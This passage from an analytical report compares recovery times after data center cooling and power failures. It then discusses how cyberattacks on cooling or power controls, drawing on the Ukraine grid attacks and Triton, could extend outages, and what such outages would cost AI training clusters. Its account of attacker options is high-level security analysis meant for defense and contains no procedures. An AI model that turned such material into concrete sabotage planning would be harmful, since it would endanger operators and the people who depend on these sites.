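| Outage | Length of main outage | Time after the repair | Share after the repair |
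|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London 2022 | 18 h 23 min | 14 h 15 min | 78% |
| Google, London 2026 | 6 h 8 min | 4 h 48 min | 78% |
| Google, Netherlands 2026 | 14 h 55 min | 10 h 29 min | 70% |
| Microsoft, Sydney 2023 | 12 h 10 min | 10 h 28 min | 86% |
| Amazon, Virginia 2026 | 27 h 44 min | 6 h 14 min | 22% |

The two London figures match by coincidence. With the times in Google's preliminary report, the 2022 share would be 67%. The Dutch share drops from 70% to 55% if the outage ends at 11:36, as in the first table, instead of at Google's official end time. On any of these figures, restarting still took more than half of the outage in the first four cases.

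The repairs in Sydney, the Netherlands and London in 2026 were short because staff could restore cooling or power with equipment that still worked. Google has not said what its 2022 repair involved. Even after a short repair, checking the storage and restarting services in order takes hours. In London in 2026, the servers were without power for 80 minutes. Halving that time would have shortened the outage by 40 minutes, or 11%, while halving the restart time would have shortened it by 2 hours and 24 minutes, or 39%.

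A power failure at an Azure data center in Texas in December 2024 followed the same pattern. According to ghoul-ssz's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a repost of Microsoft's account, staff began to restore power after 93 minutes, but the outage lasted 24 hours and 50 minutes, so about 94% of it came after power began to return.

In Virginia, the repair took 78% of the recovery time, and Amazon has not explained why it was slow. The restart's share is small partly because much of the restart overlapped with the repair.

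A longer repair also lowers the restart's share, even if the restart takes the same time. If the servers in London in 2026 had been without power for ten more hours, the restart's share would have fallen from 78% to 30%. Estimating the repair and the restart separately and adding them is therefore safer than multiplying a repair time by a fixed ratio. Neither method works when data storage breaks, as it did at the London hospitals.

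### Why the Dutch hall warmed slowly

The Dutch hall took 2 hours and 5 minutes to reach 44 °C, about 150 times as long as in the simple estimate from the first section. That estimate counts only the air, so a hall with a megawatt of servers warms by 25 °C a minute and goes from an assumed starting temperature of 24 °C to 44 °C in 48 seconds.

The metal in the racks explains part of the difference. Including it slows the estimate to 2 °C a minute, so the same rise takes ten minutes, but that is still twelve times as fast as the Dutch hall warmed. A hall with the same air and racks would warm as slowly as the Dutch one only if its uncooled heat were about 80 kilowatts. A light load, the early shutdowns and heat soaking into the walls and floor could all have slowed the warming. Cold water probably helped very little, since the pumps had stopped. Google has not published the hall's size or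 load, so nobody can separate these effects.

A data center that loses cooling can warm slowly at first and then faster. In the 2018 Azure outage in Texas, stored cooling held the temperature down for a while. Once it ran out, the temperature rose quickly, and the automatic shutdown came too late to save some of the hardware, according to TechTarget's *Learn from these Microsofts Azure outage postmortem takeaways*.

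### Missing spares and shared causes

In two of the six accidents, spare equipment was already out of service. Construction had disabled the second cooling system in the Netherlands, and staff had disconnected feed B for repairs in London in 2026. In Sydney, both of Microsoft's standby chillers were available, but one did not start. Equinix reported no missing spare in Singapore, and neither Google in 2022 nor Amazon in Virginia said whether all their spares were available.

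Two out of six is a lot if spares are out of service only a few percent of the time, but published outages overstate how often spares are unavailable. Suppose a site's spare is unavailable 5% of the time, and a fault always causes an outage without the spare but does so only 2% of the time with it. Out of 1,000 faults, 50 happen while the spare is unavailable, and all 50 cause outages. The other 950 cause 19. So 72% of the outages happen during the 5% of the time when the spare is unavailable, and the public never hears of the 931 faults that caused no outage.

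Maintenance or construction was under way during three of the six accidents: the two with missing spares and the one in Singapore, where Equinix was upgrading a system. The Daejeon fire and the cooling failure that halted the derivatives exchange CME in November 2025 also began during planned work. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the CME failure to a procedural error during maintenance. Nobody reported maintenance in the other three accidents (London in 2022, Sydney and Virginia).

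Common-cause failures are even more widespread. Heat disabled several cooling systems in London in 2022, a voltage dip stopped all five running chillers in Sydney, and another dip tripped both feeds in the Netherlands. In London in 2026, both controllers made the same error because they ran identical logic. In Singapore, one signal apparently closed several valves. The Virginia accident is the only one without an identified common cause, though several chillers stopped at once, which suggests there was one. Common causes are to be expected at sites with spare equipment, because a single independent failure seldom causes an outage there.

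### Manual work and failed failover

Staff restored equipment by hand in at least three accidents. They restarted chillers on the roofs in Sydney, switched the pumps to manual in the Netherlands, and connected the standby grid supply in London in 2026. How staff made the other three repairs is unknown.

Computers also needed manual work, often because automatic tools could not cope with many failures at once. According to Google Cloud, the system that replaces failed machines for Apigee Edge, a service that connects companies' programs, could not handle several going down together in October 2026, so engineers had to step in. Some machines then failed to reach an outside software source and started with an old version, which caused further delay. In London in 2022, about 6% of the affected installations of Filestore, a file storage service, did not recover automatically. Google Cloud reported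 that engineers finished recovering them more than 17 hours after the rest.

Failover did not work as designed for at least some customers in five of the six accidents. In the sixth, in the Netherlands, Google did not report any failover failures. All three affected services there ran on specialised equipment at the site, so customers may have had no automatic failover.

Some failovers worked, but only after several hours. In 2022 Google's Cloud Tasks service, which runs background jobs, needed 3 hours and 19 minutes to move work out of the powered-down building. A reader of Brent Ozar's blog wrote that databases switched to their copies eight hours into a later 12-hour Azure outage in the eastern United States.

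Services can also fail because something they depend on fails. In 2022 Google ran the London part of Secret Manager, which stores passwords and keys for customers' programs, in the building that overheated. The London service was down for 77 minutes that afternoon, and some applications in the region could not start new copies without it.

### How typical these outages are

Serious outages are uncommon. Donnellan and colleagues report that half of the 754 operators in a 2025 survey had an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. A tenth of the operators that had outages called their worst one serious or severe, which is about 38 operators, or one in 20 of those surveyed.

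Publicly reported outages are worse than average. Uptime Institute tracked 122 of them in 2025 and rated 34% serious or severe, compared with 10% in the operator survey. Uptime's list leaves out negligible outages, but removing those from the survey would raise its share only to about 16%. The gap between publicly reported outages and outages in general is probably wider still, because the survey asked each operator about its worst outage.

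The six accidents were long for publicly reported outages. About 55% of such outages ended within 12 hours, but only one of the six did, the London power failure of 2026. The Sydney outage lasted 12 hours and ten minutes.

Cooling failures are also overrepresented among the six accidents. In five of them, a loss of cooling shut down most or all of the affected servers. In the 2025 survey, cooling was the main cause of 14% of operators' most recent outages with an impact, far behind power. Only 96 operators answered, so that is about 13 outages. The gap may also partly reflect how causes are classified, because voltage dips caused the cooling failures in Sydney and the Netherlands, and such failures could be counted under power in a survey that allows only one main cause.

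Operators report that human error contributes to most outages. In Uptime's 2026 resiliency survey, 92% of 220 respondents said it had played some part in their significant outages. The most common form was staff not following procedures, which 59% of those who answered a follow-up question named. These answers support the evidence from Singapore and Daejeon, but only about three in ten respondents called human error a major contributor.

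Cost estimates vary widely. In the 2025 survey, 57% of operators said their most recent major outage cost more than $100,000, and 20% said it cost more than $1 million. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites the monitoring company New Relic's average of $1.85 million an hour for high-impact business outages. At that rate, an outage would cost $1 million in about 32 minutes. Both sources could be right, because a few very expensive outages raise an average and New Relic counted only high-impact ones. Neither measures the total cost of a cloud outage, which includes losses to thousands of customers.

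### A count that nearly doubled

The Energy Incident Register, a public database built from published reports, seems to show the opposite trend to Uptime's falling outage rate. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* (October 2026) bases its headline on the register. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026), a Russian article based on DCD's report, lists 8 incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025, and 19 so far in 2026.

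The two findings are compatible because the register counts incidents worldwide, and that total can rise while each site becomes safer if there are more sites. Donnellan and colleagues similarly think that fires may have become more frequent partly because companies are building so many data centers.

The register's count also depends heavily on how hard its editors search. It first listed 93 incidents since 2010, 47 of them from 2024 or later. Soon afterwards it listed 174, because the editors had added 78 older incidents and only three recent ones. This raised the average for 2010 to 2023 from about three a year to about nine, so the eight in 2024 now look ordinary. The count still jumps in 2025, though some of that increase may reflect closer press attention.

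Of the first 93 incidents in the Energy Incident Register, 52 involved fire or heat. The register attributes 22 of the 93 to UPS equipment and battery rooms and 15 to backup generators, but the equipment involved in 53 is unidentified, and identifying it could change the ranking completely. The register is of little use for comparing costs because its damage figures are its own estimates and only subscribers can see them. For example, the entry about a car that hit a transformer in India shows other readers only a blurred range.

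### The damage operators do not count

The six accidents are included because they have usable public records, so they are not a random sample, even of large outages. Similar outages are missing. For example, Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a power failure at a single data center in the western United States that disrupted services for more than 20 hours in February 2026.

Publicity depends mostly on how many customers notice. Haranas's list of the year's ten biggest cloud outages includes the Gulf strikes, Virginia and London, but not the Dutch outage, which affected only a few dozen known customers. Yet the Dutch report is the only cloud company report in this group that gives a hall temperature. Donnellan and colleagues acknowledge that their public data over-represents large consumer-facing services and countries with open media.

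This selection biases the recovery times in both directions. Small outages that staff fix quickly rarely lead to a detailed report, so published recovery times tend to be longer than usual. But the companies that publish such reports tend to have many engineers, automated tools and other zones to fall back on. A smaller operator with the same fault could take much longer to recover, as the London hospitals did.

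The records of hardware damage are worse, because none of the cloud companies in the table has published how many servers or drives it lost. After the 2018 outage in Texas, Microsoft said only that "a significant number" of storage servers had been damaged. In outage reports, companies mainly tell customers when their services will work again, and they can replace a broken server without customers knowing.

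The only counts of damaged computing equipment come from two public bodies, the London hospital trust and the South Korean government, and both had unusually bad losses. The cloud companies have published no counts, so an average loss cannot be calculated. The published reports are consistent with a cloud hall losing either a handful of drives or several hundred after overheating for two hours.

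## What accidents do and do not show about attacks

A data hall that loses its chillers heats up at the same rate whether a voltage dip or a saboteur stopped them, so accidents are good evidence of an attack's first physical effects.

The comparison holds only if everything else is the same. An attacker might stop more equipment than an accident would, or interfere with whatever would otherwise have switched the servers off in time. The difference grows once repair begins, because a saboteur, unlike a fault, may react when staff find a way around the problem.

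The same kind of equipment has failed both by accident and because of an attack. The National Academies' *Federal Facilities Council Control System Security White Paper* gives an example of each, both involving an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Before a gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California, in 2010, work to replace a UPS had shut down the gas company's control system. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers tampered with a UPS before they cut off the electricity, so that backup power would fail during the blackout.

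Accidents can support three conflicting forecasts: that an attack would do limited harm, that it would do more harm than any accident so far, and that it would usually do less. The Ukrainian attack is a useful test of all three because investigators published so much about it.

### No confirmed case at a commercial data center

No operator or government appears to have publicly confirmed a cyberattack that stopped a commercial data center's cooling or power. The Gulf strikes were a military attack on the buildings themselves. According to Data Center Post's *Closing the Cyber-Physical Gap in Data Center Security*, governments writing new security rules "aren't waiting for a confirmed attack on a data center". The security company Dragos also treats the threat as hypothetical. Its *Data Centre Operations* uses the Singapore accident to argue that cooling is a plausible target. It adds that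 documents leaked in 2021, which press reports linked to the Iranian government, showed an interest in building management systems.

Some published accounts are easy to mistake for reports of confirmed attacks. BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* opens with a scenario, invented by the consultancy to discuss insurance, in which a breach of a building management system causes a data center outage. TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* describes serious flaws in equipment that controls backup power and cooling. These flaws make an attack possible but don't show that one has happened.

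Survey figures don't settle the question either. Uptime Institute's *Cybersecurity and the cost of human error* (2025) reports that cyber incidents caused twice as many outages in 2024 as in an average year from 2020 to 2023. That count can include ransomware attacks on ordinary computers, which don't require access to a chiller or a breaker.

The closest claimed attack was on Planeta, a Russian research center that processes satellite data. In January 2024, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said hackers had destroyed 280 servers there and disabled the air conditioning, humidity control and regulation of the emergency power supply. The Record's *Ukrainian hackers claim attack on Russian scientific research center* notes that nobody could independently verify this.

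Operators keep many outages confidential, so an attack may have happened without becoming public. The best-documented attack on a server room's power supply was a small part of the Ukraine attack, and the servers belonged to an electricity company.

### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 15:30 on 23 December 2015, attackers who had taken over the control system of a Ukrainian electricity distributor opened circuit breakers at substations while staff watched the cursors on their screens move on their own. Within half an hour the attackers had done the same at two more companies, and about 225,000 customers had lost power. These details come from CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff, and from *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016). The US government later attributed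 the attack to the Russian state.

One company cut off remote access, but only in time to save a single substation. Staff eventually took their control systems offline and sent technicians to close the breakers by hand. Power was back within six hours. Behr and Sobczak (2016), in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*, explain that this was possible because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times.

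The attackers had also tried to slow the recovery.

| What they did | Effect on the recovery |
|---|---|
| Cut backup power to server rooms and a telephone system | One control center could not restart its computers |
| Disabled communication devices at substations | Staff could not operate those substations remotely, and the manufacturer could not repair the devices |
| Erased computers | Staff could no longer see the state of the network |
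| Flooded call centers with fake calls | Customers could not report where the power was out |

The control systems took far longer to recover than the electricity supply. Two months after the attack, CISA reported that all three companies were still working under constraints. They spent months in "manual mode" because they could not trust their own networks, according to *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016).

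The six hours without power in Ukraine correspond only to the repair time in a data center outage. Lights come on as soon as somebody closes the breaker, but a cloud company still has to check its storage and restart its services. If a six-hour repair were followed by the 14 hours Google needed to restore service in London in 2022, customers would wait about 20 hours. None of the data center accidents led to anything like Ukraine's months of manual operation.

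### The case for limited harm

On the most reassuring view, an attack on cooling would disrupt a cloud company for about a day. The servers produce the heat that threatens them, so switching them off ends most of the danger, and many can shut themselves down. In the Netherlands, all six storage clusters had shut down before Google's engineers received their alert about the hall. Even if an attacker controlled every pump and chiller, many servers could still measure their own temperature and shut down. This protects the hardware but causes an outage, and the cloud companies recovered from most such outages within about a day.

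*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, E-ISAC, comes close to this view. It rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and few of the country's consumers lost power, but says the affected companies would probably have rated it high or critical.

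A second attack, in December 2016, also had a limited effect. It opened every breaker at a transmission station north of Kyiv, and operators restored power about an hour later. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) reports that the attackers had meant to do far more damage. Even a capable group that wants to destroy equipment may fall well short of doing so.

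But undamaged servers are useless without cooling, and attacks have broken cooling equipment. NPR's *A new cold war* (2026) describes a cyberattack on a large food plant in Israel, where an engineer smelled smoke from the industrial freezers and found broken compressors. The plant stopped for more than a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad. The compressor in a chiller does much the same job as one in a freezer. A data center that lost its chillers this way could be shut down for a week, even with its servers intact, unless the operator could bring in temporary cooling.

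None of the six data center accidents is known to have broken a chiller beyond repair, though Google in 2022 and Amazon in Virginia never said what their repairs involved. The accidents are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an attack did break one beyond repair.

A recent British outage also lasted days. In July 2026 a power plant was offline for four days after an attack by suspected Iranian hackers, according to Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. The energy minister confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator". James Griffiths, a former adviser to the intelligence agency GCHQ, thought four days might count as a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. Nobody has published how much of that time was spent on repairs and how much on investigation.

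### What an attacker can add

After the British attack, Dan Bird of the security company Horizon3.ai warned that the next one "could hit multiple smaller operators at once". Attackers have already interfered with cooling on that scale. In October 2026, a cyberattack disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets (Bosch, 2026, *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers*). The following month, someone tampered with cooling controls at three French blood banks. It was unclear whether the incidents were connected (Matishak, 2026, *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks*).

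Damage grows faster than the number of sites hit. Cloud customers rely on failover to a healthy zone, and the Gulf strikes showed that losing two zones is much worse than losing one. Repairs also take longer if the sites need the same specialists. The Dutch repair took 4 hours and 41 minutes, so one team repairing four such sites in turn would need nearly 19 hours, not counting travel, to restore cooling at the last one.

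An attacker can also make staff doubt what they see. In most of the accidents, staff could assume that temperature readings were roughly right and that pumps would respond to commands, but staff in Ukraine could not trust their systems in this way. One of the analysts told Insurance Journal (2016) that the attackers "sort of blinded them in every way possible". CISA now advises companies to plan as if the control system is working against them. Staff then have to check every important reading and command by other means, which slows even simple repairs.

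An attacker's ability to choose the moment may matter less in practice than in theory. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine had been inside the power companies' networks for more than six months. December in Kyiv averages about -2 °C, but on the day they struck, temperatures rose above 10 °C across much of the country, so the outage put fewer lives at risk than it would have on a typical December day. They may not have cared about the weather, or they may have had other reasons for the date. Either way, an estimate of harm that assumes the worst possible moment could be too high.

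The Ukrainian outage was also short even though the control systems stayed impaired, which is evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts. Restoring and maintaining service without working controls might be harder at a data center. Electricity distributors keep repair crews at branch offices across their territory, and a breaker that a technician has closed normally stays closed. A cooling plant needs continual adjustment as the weather and the servers' workload change, so running it by hand ties up staff for as long as the controls are out of use. Keeping four extra people on site around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, or 17 full-time employees before holidays and sickness. A large cloud company could staff one site this way but would struggle to staff ten.

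### How much depended on bad luck

The accidents could also make attacks look more dangerous than they are. Redundancy absorbs most faults, and the public mainly hears about the few that cause outages. In London in October 2026, a cable failed while the other feed was out for repair, and a flaw in the control logic then kept the generators off. A saboteur who cut the same cable a month earlier would probably not have caused an outage.

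This view has no prominent advocate, but one of its premises comes from the Uptime Institute. The institute predicts in Data Centre Solutions' *Uptime publishes annual outage analysis report 2026* (2026) that failures will increasingly come from complex interactions between systems rather than from a single fault. Such interactions surprise even the engineers who built the site, so an outsider would have trouble causing them on purpose.

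The attacks on Ukraine's power grid give this view some support. The attackers needed months of preparation. According to CISA, they also broke into three other organisations without disrupting their operations, so only half of the known intrusions led to a power cut.

But some of the unlucky conditions behind the accidents lasted for days or longer. The second feed in London had been disconnected for six days when the cable failed. A cable that fails once in 20 years on average has only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of failing during a particular six-day period. Accidents of this kind are therefore rare, but those odds don't apply to an attacker who knows about the weakness.

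Other accidents needed hardly any bad luck. In Singapore, one mistaken signal was apparently enough. The Ukrainian attackers didn't depend on a rare combination of faults either, because they used the same controls staff used every day. Control equipment at data centers may also be easier to attack than its owners think. In *OT security*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, O'Brien (2025) notes that many operators still depend on control equipment and software that is at least a decade old and has no modern protection.

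The accidents probably overstate what a typical attempt would achieve, since most attempts would fail or backup equipment would take over. They are better evidence of what happens once an attacker has stopped the cooling or the power. Even then, they do not set an upper limit on the damage, because an attacker can also break equipment, attack several sites or interfere with repairs.

### Telling sabotage from an accident

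Within minutes, the staff in Ukraine could see that somebody else was controlling their computers. Even so, the outage first went on record as a "temporary malfunction", and one of the companies logged the flood of fake calls as a technical failure. The attack a year later was harder to recognise. According to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017), the cause puzzled the grid operator's engineers, who had to consider both an equipment failure and another cyberattack.

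Companies also make the opposite mistake of blaming an accidental failure on an attack. The SANS investigators were privately sceptical of the Ukrainian government's claim at first because, in their experience, industrial companies often have reliability problems and wrongly blame malware they happen to find on the network afterwards.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why finding malware proves so little. Suppose that:

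- one in 1,000 cooling failures is sabotage
- investigators find malware after 90% of the sabotage
- they also find unrelated malware after 5% of the accidents

Out of 100,000 failures, 100 are sabotage, and investigators find malware after 90 of them. They also find it after 4,995 of the 99,900 accidents. So when investigators find malware, the chance that sabotage caused the failure is 90 out of 5,085, or just under 2%. The chance would be much higher in a country at war, where a larger share of failures are sabotage.

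Data center engineers disagree about how readily to suspect an attack. In January 2024, when members of a mailing list for network operators were discussing an overheated data center, Lamar Owen wrote that an attack was possible if the chillers were connected to a building management network. Tom Beecher called it "completely unreasonable and inappropriate" to insinuate that without evidence. Owen (2024) replied in *"Hypothetical" Datacenter Overheating* that if all the chillers at Owen's own small data centers stopped together, the investigation would look for intruders as well as other possible causes. On the invented numbers above, both engineers have a point, because a 2% chance of an attack is high enough to justify a search but too low to justify an accusation.

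The most useful clues to whether a failure was an accident or an attack come from outside the control system, because an intruder may have altered its records. In Sydney, for example, a thunderstorm and a dip in the grid voltage explained why the chillers had stopped. A mistaken command is harder to classify, since a contractor and an attacker can leave the same entry in a log. The operator has to find out who sent the command and whether that person meant to send it.

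An accidental outage can also create an opening for an attack. In a 2024 survey by the Uptime Institute, 3% of operators reported an outage that had resulted in a cyberattack within the previous three years. In the same survey, 25% reported power-related problems and 19% reported cooling-related ones. Uptime explains that a power failure can weaken a site's cyber defenses if nobody has backed up their settings.

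### When to restart

Restarting a plant before finding the cause of a shutdown can lead to a second one. In June 2017 a cyberattack known as Triton shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Control Global reports that staff sent the safety devices that had stopped the plant to their manufacturer, which found nothing wrong with them. The malware was on the computer engineers used to program those devices. Staff restarted the plant with the malware still in place and discovered it only after another shutdown in August.

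But a search takes time, and customers are without service while it lasts. If the aim is only to keep the total outage short, a delay is worthwhile when

time spent searching < chance of a repeat attack × length of the outage it would cause

Suppose a second outage would last 20 hours and a search would certainly prevent it. If the chance of a repeat is 2%, staff should search for no more than 24 minutes before they restart, but at 50% a search of up to ten hours is reasonable. A much longer search would be justified if a repeat could also wreck the chillers, as happened to the freezers in Israel.

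Certainty usually comes too late to help with this decision. The US government published its findings on Ukraine two months after the attack, and even then its team had not been able to examine the technical evidence independently. The attackers had deleted some of the logs.

The Ukrainian companies avoided most of the dilemma. They disconnected the control systems, restored power by hand and investigated afterwards, so distrust of their networks delayed the return to automatic operation but not the return of electricity. A data center could do the same if its pumps and chillers can run without the suspect controllers. Staff would first have to check temperatures with separate thermometers and confirm that the servers could still shut themselves down. If the equipment can't run without those controllers, staff have to check or replace them before restarting the hall.

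### Defenses that work for both

Operators rarely know the cause of a failure within the first hour, so the most useful defenses work against both accidents and attacks.

The most important safeguard is a protective shutdown that doesn't depend on the building's control system. CISA advises companies to write and practise plans for running or shutting down safely while the control system is interfering with operations. In a data center, that means temperature sensors and shutdown commands that an intruder in the cooling controls can't reach. The building's controls must also be unable to trigger the shutdown. Otherwise, someone could use them to cause an outage without touching a chiller. A faulty sensor can also cause an automatic shutdown of healthy servers. Requiring two of three sensors to agree reduces that risk, provided the three don't share software or wiring.

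Staff also need to practise manual operation. Behr and Sobczak report that US grid operators began to take manual controls seriously after the Ukrainian attack. A modern plant may have fewer of these controls, and staff who have never used them will be slow. The Dutch pumps had a manual mode, but the repair still took more than four hours. SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access quickly and how to separate the control systems from other networks safely. A data center should also rehearse with several machines down at once, at night, with only the normal shift on site. Otherwise the exercise will not test for the staffing problem that Microsoft had in Sydney.

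Backups have to be out of reach of both fires and intruders. A copy in another building would have saved the documents that South Korea lost in Daejeon, but an attacker with the right passwords might erase that copy too. At least one copy should be stored where even the site's own administrators can't delete it. The controllers need backups as much as the servers do. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to lock away a trusted copy of each controller's program and settings, so that staff can compare it with the running version or use it to rebuild a controller they no longer trust.

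They also advise companies to work out how many spare control and communication devices they would need after an attack. The devices the attackers disabled at the Ukrainian substations were minor parts of the network, but without them staff could not operate those substations from the control room.

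## What such outages would cost an AI training cluster

AI companies train large models on clusters of accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that AI needs. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the largest clusters have 100,000 or more. A training cluster can lose power or cooling in the same ways as a cloud data center. When it goes down, the developer mainly loses time. Outside customers lose service only if the site also runs finished models for the public.

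Most developers use synchronous training, in which each GPU works through its own share of the data. The GPUs then combine their results, update the model and start the next step together, so one failed GPU stops them all. A second zone may not be available to take over, because keeping a spare cluster of that size idle would be very expensive. Developers instead regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the partly trained model and whatever else the software needs to continue from that point.

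### How much time an outage costs

time lost = work since the last checkpoint + outage + restart

The outage lasts until the servers, storage and network work again, and the restart is the time then needed to get the training job running. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, and needs up to 10 minutes to restart a job on about 100,000 GPUs.

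The table assumes a 30-minute checkpoint interval, a failure just before the next save, and a 10-minute restart. Six hours is roughly the length of Google's main London outage in October 2026, and 35 hours is the time from the 2022 power-down until Google closed that incident. Five months is the assumed outage if equipment is destroyed, and is between the recovery times in Daejeon and the Gulf.

| Outage | Time lost | Share of a 90-day run | GPU-hours lost on 100,000 GPUs |
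|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 h 40 min | 0.3% | 670,000 |
| 35 hours | 35 h 40 min | 1.7% | 3.6 million |
| 5 months (150 days) | 150 days | 167% | 360 million |

For every dollar that a GPU costs the developer per hour, leaving the GPUs idle wastes $670,000 in the six-hour outage, $3.6 million in the 35-hour outage and $360 million in the five-month outage. The last figure is probably too high for GPUs that survive, since the owner could move them to another site within five months. The owner also has to pay to replace any GPUs that don't survive.

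Saving checkpoints more often would hardly help in a long outage. The 30 minutes of lost work make up 7.5% of the loss in the six-hour case and 1.4% in the 35-hour case. Staff who see a hall warming up may also have time to save a checkpoint before shutting it down.

The restart time is harder to estimate. Meta's figure of 10 minutes applies when nearly all the machines are healthy, but after a power failure thousands of servers have to start at once, and some of them won't. In London in October 2026, Google counted its virtual machines as recovered when 99.5% of them worked. If 99.5% of a cluster's 100,000 GPUs worked, 500 would still be missing, and a synchronous job that needed them all could not start until staff found replacements or made the job smaller. The last machines to recover therefore matter more in training than in a cloud region. But even if the restart took 12 hours, a six-hour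 outage would lengthen the run by only 0.9%.

The formula also holds only if the last checkpoint survives. If the only copies are in a building that burns down, the developer loses all the training done so far, as South Korea's civil servants lost their documents. Keeping a copy in another region prevents this and is not very hard. A checkpoint of a model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 32 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer that in about 43 minutes.

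### Interruptions in ordinary training runs

Developers save checkpoints so often because large training runs break down frequently. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted about every three hours for 54 days, according to *GoCkpt* (2025). In a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 678 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPU memory caused 155 of them, and cooling problems caused two.

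A count of interruptions is a poor measure of how much a cooling failure would disrupt training, because it gives a failed memory chip the same weight as an overheated building. The total time lost is more useful. The job spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. At that rate, a 90-day run would lose 65 to 108 hours. Developers already tolerate more lost time from routine faults than a single 35-hour outage would add.

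Smaller clusters fail less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines training on 504 GPUs, where an abnormal stop occurred about every 56 hours. The 23 stops lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each, slightly less than half of the 2.2-hour checkpoint interval. Failures at random moments would lose half the interval on average. Some stops lost only a few minutes of work because the operators had ended the job just after a save, while some unexpected failures lost two to three hours.

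Salpekar and colleagues estimate that routine failures occur every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If each restart takes 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, go to training. The true share could be lower, because this calculation leaves out the work that the GPUs have to repeat. *PHOENIX* (2026), which models the effects of failures, attributes low efficiency at this scale to both repeated work and restarts. But failures may be less frequent. If the servers in Meta's smaller job held eight GPUs each, its failure rate would imply one failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

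Meta's solution is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each a group of thousands of GPUs with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its replica stops while the others continue training. The stopped replica later copies the current state of the model from a healthy replica and rejoins. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%.

The same design could limit the damage from a cooling failure. A cluster of this size spans several buildings, and Meta keeps each replica inside one building. If a cluster filled five equal buildings and one of them lost cooling for 35 hours, the other four could in principle continue at four fifths of the normal speed, so the run would lose about 7 hours instead of 35. But Meta designed the system to handle failed GPUs and servers, and losing a whole building at once would be much harder to handle.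 The buildings also have to be close together for the network to work well, so a grid failure or a military attack could stop them all.

### CoreWeave's cooling failures

The best recent evidence from an AI site comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs. On 20 November 2026, the cooling failed in part of a data center that CoreWeave calls US-EAST-15A. A copy of its status notice in outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026) gives the start time as 21:33 UTC. By 21:36, CoreWeave had already switched off some of its servers to reduce the heat. Either the hall had warmed very quickly or the trouble had begun before 21:33.

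Customers also reported problems with storage, which can delay a training job even if its GPUs are working, because the job has to read its last checkpoint before it can continue. CoreWeave marked the incident as resolved after 17 hours and 39 minutes, according to outages.live. CoreWeave did not publish a temperature, the number of GPUs affected or a separate time for the cooling repair.

The November failure was the third at this site in a month. Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* has the notices from the first two:

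| Time (UTC) | What CoreWeave reported |
|---|---|
| 21:32, 22 October | The site has lost both utility feeds |
| 00:05, 23 October | Generators are running and cooling is back, but some racks need servicing |
| 03:06 | Grid power is back, and air-cooled servers are restarting first |
| 21:05 | Most capacity is back |
| 00:43, 25 October | Cooling has failed again and more racks are shutting down |
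| 02:06 | The site has lost utility power again |
| 04:27, 26 October | Power is back and most affected servers are working |
| 05:43, 3 November | The incident is resolved |

A training run that needed most of the site would have lost about 24 hours, resumed for 28, and then lost another 28. Adding 40 minutes for each restart and its repeated work brings the total loss to about 53 hours, or 2.4% of a 90-day run. CoreWeave warned that customers' jobs might be interrupted, but it did not say how many jobs were interrupted or how much training was under way at the site.

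The October failures also show how liquid cooling can slow a recovery. After the first power failure, some racks had a cooling-related hardware problem, and staff had to service their coolant before they could safely switch them on. CoreWeave restarted its liquid-cooled servers, which use Nvidia's B200 chips, only after the air-cooled ones. Since the newest AI chips often need liquid cooling, a training cluster may take longer to restart than an ordinary data hall after the same fault.

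Cooling failed at the site for a fourth time on 26 November, affecting liquid-cooled GPUs in one data hall. As of the latest update on outages.live, cooling was back and CoreWeave was restoring the equipment in batches, with no estimate of when it would finish. The site still listed the incident as open on 3 December, but that update was a week old by then, so the work may already have ended.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

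In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give its owner overwhelming power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and how long a disrupted project takes to recover is central to it. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centers. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human help.

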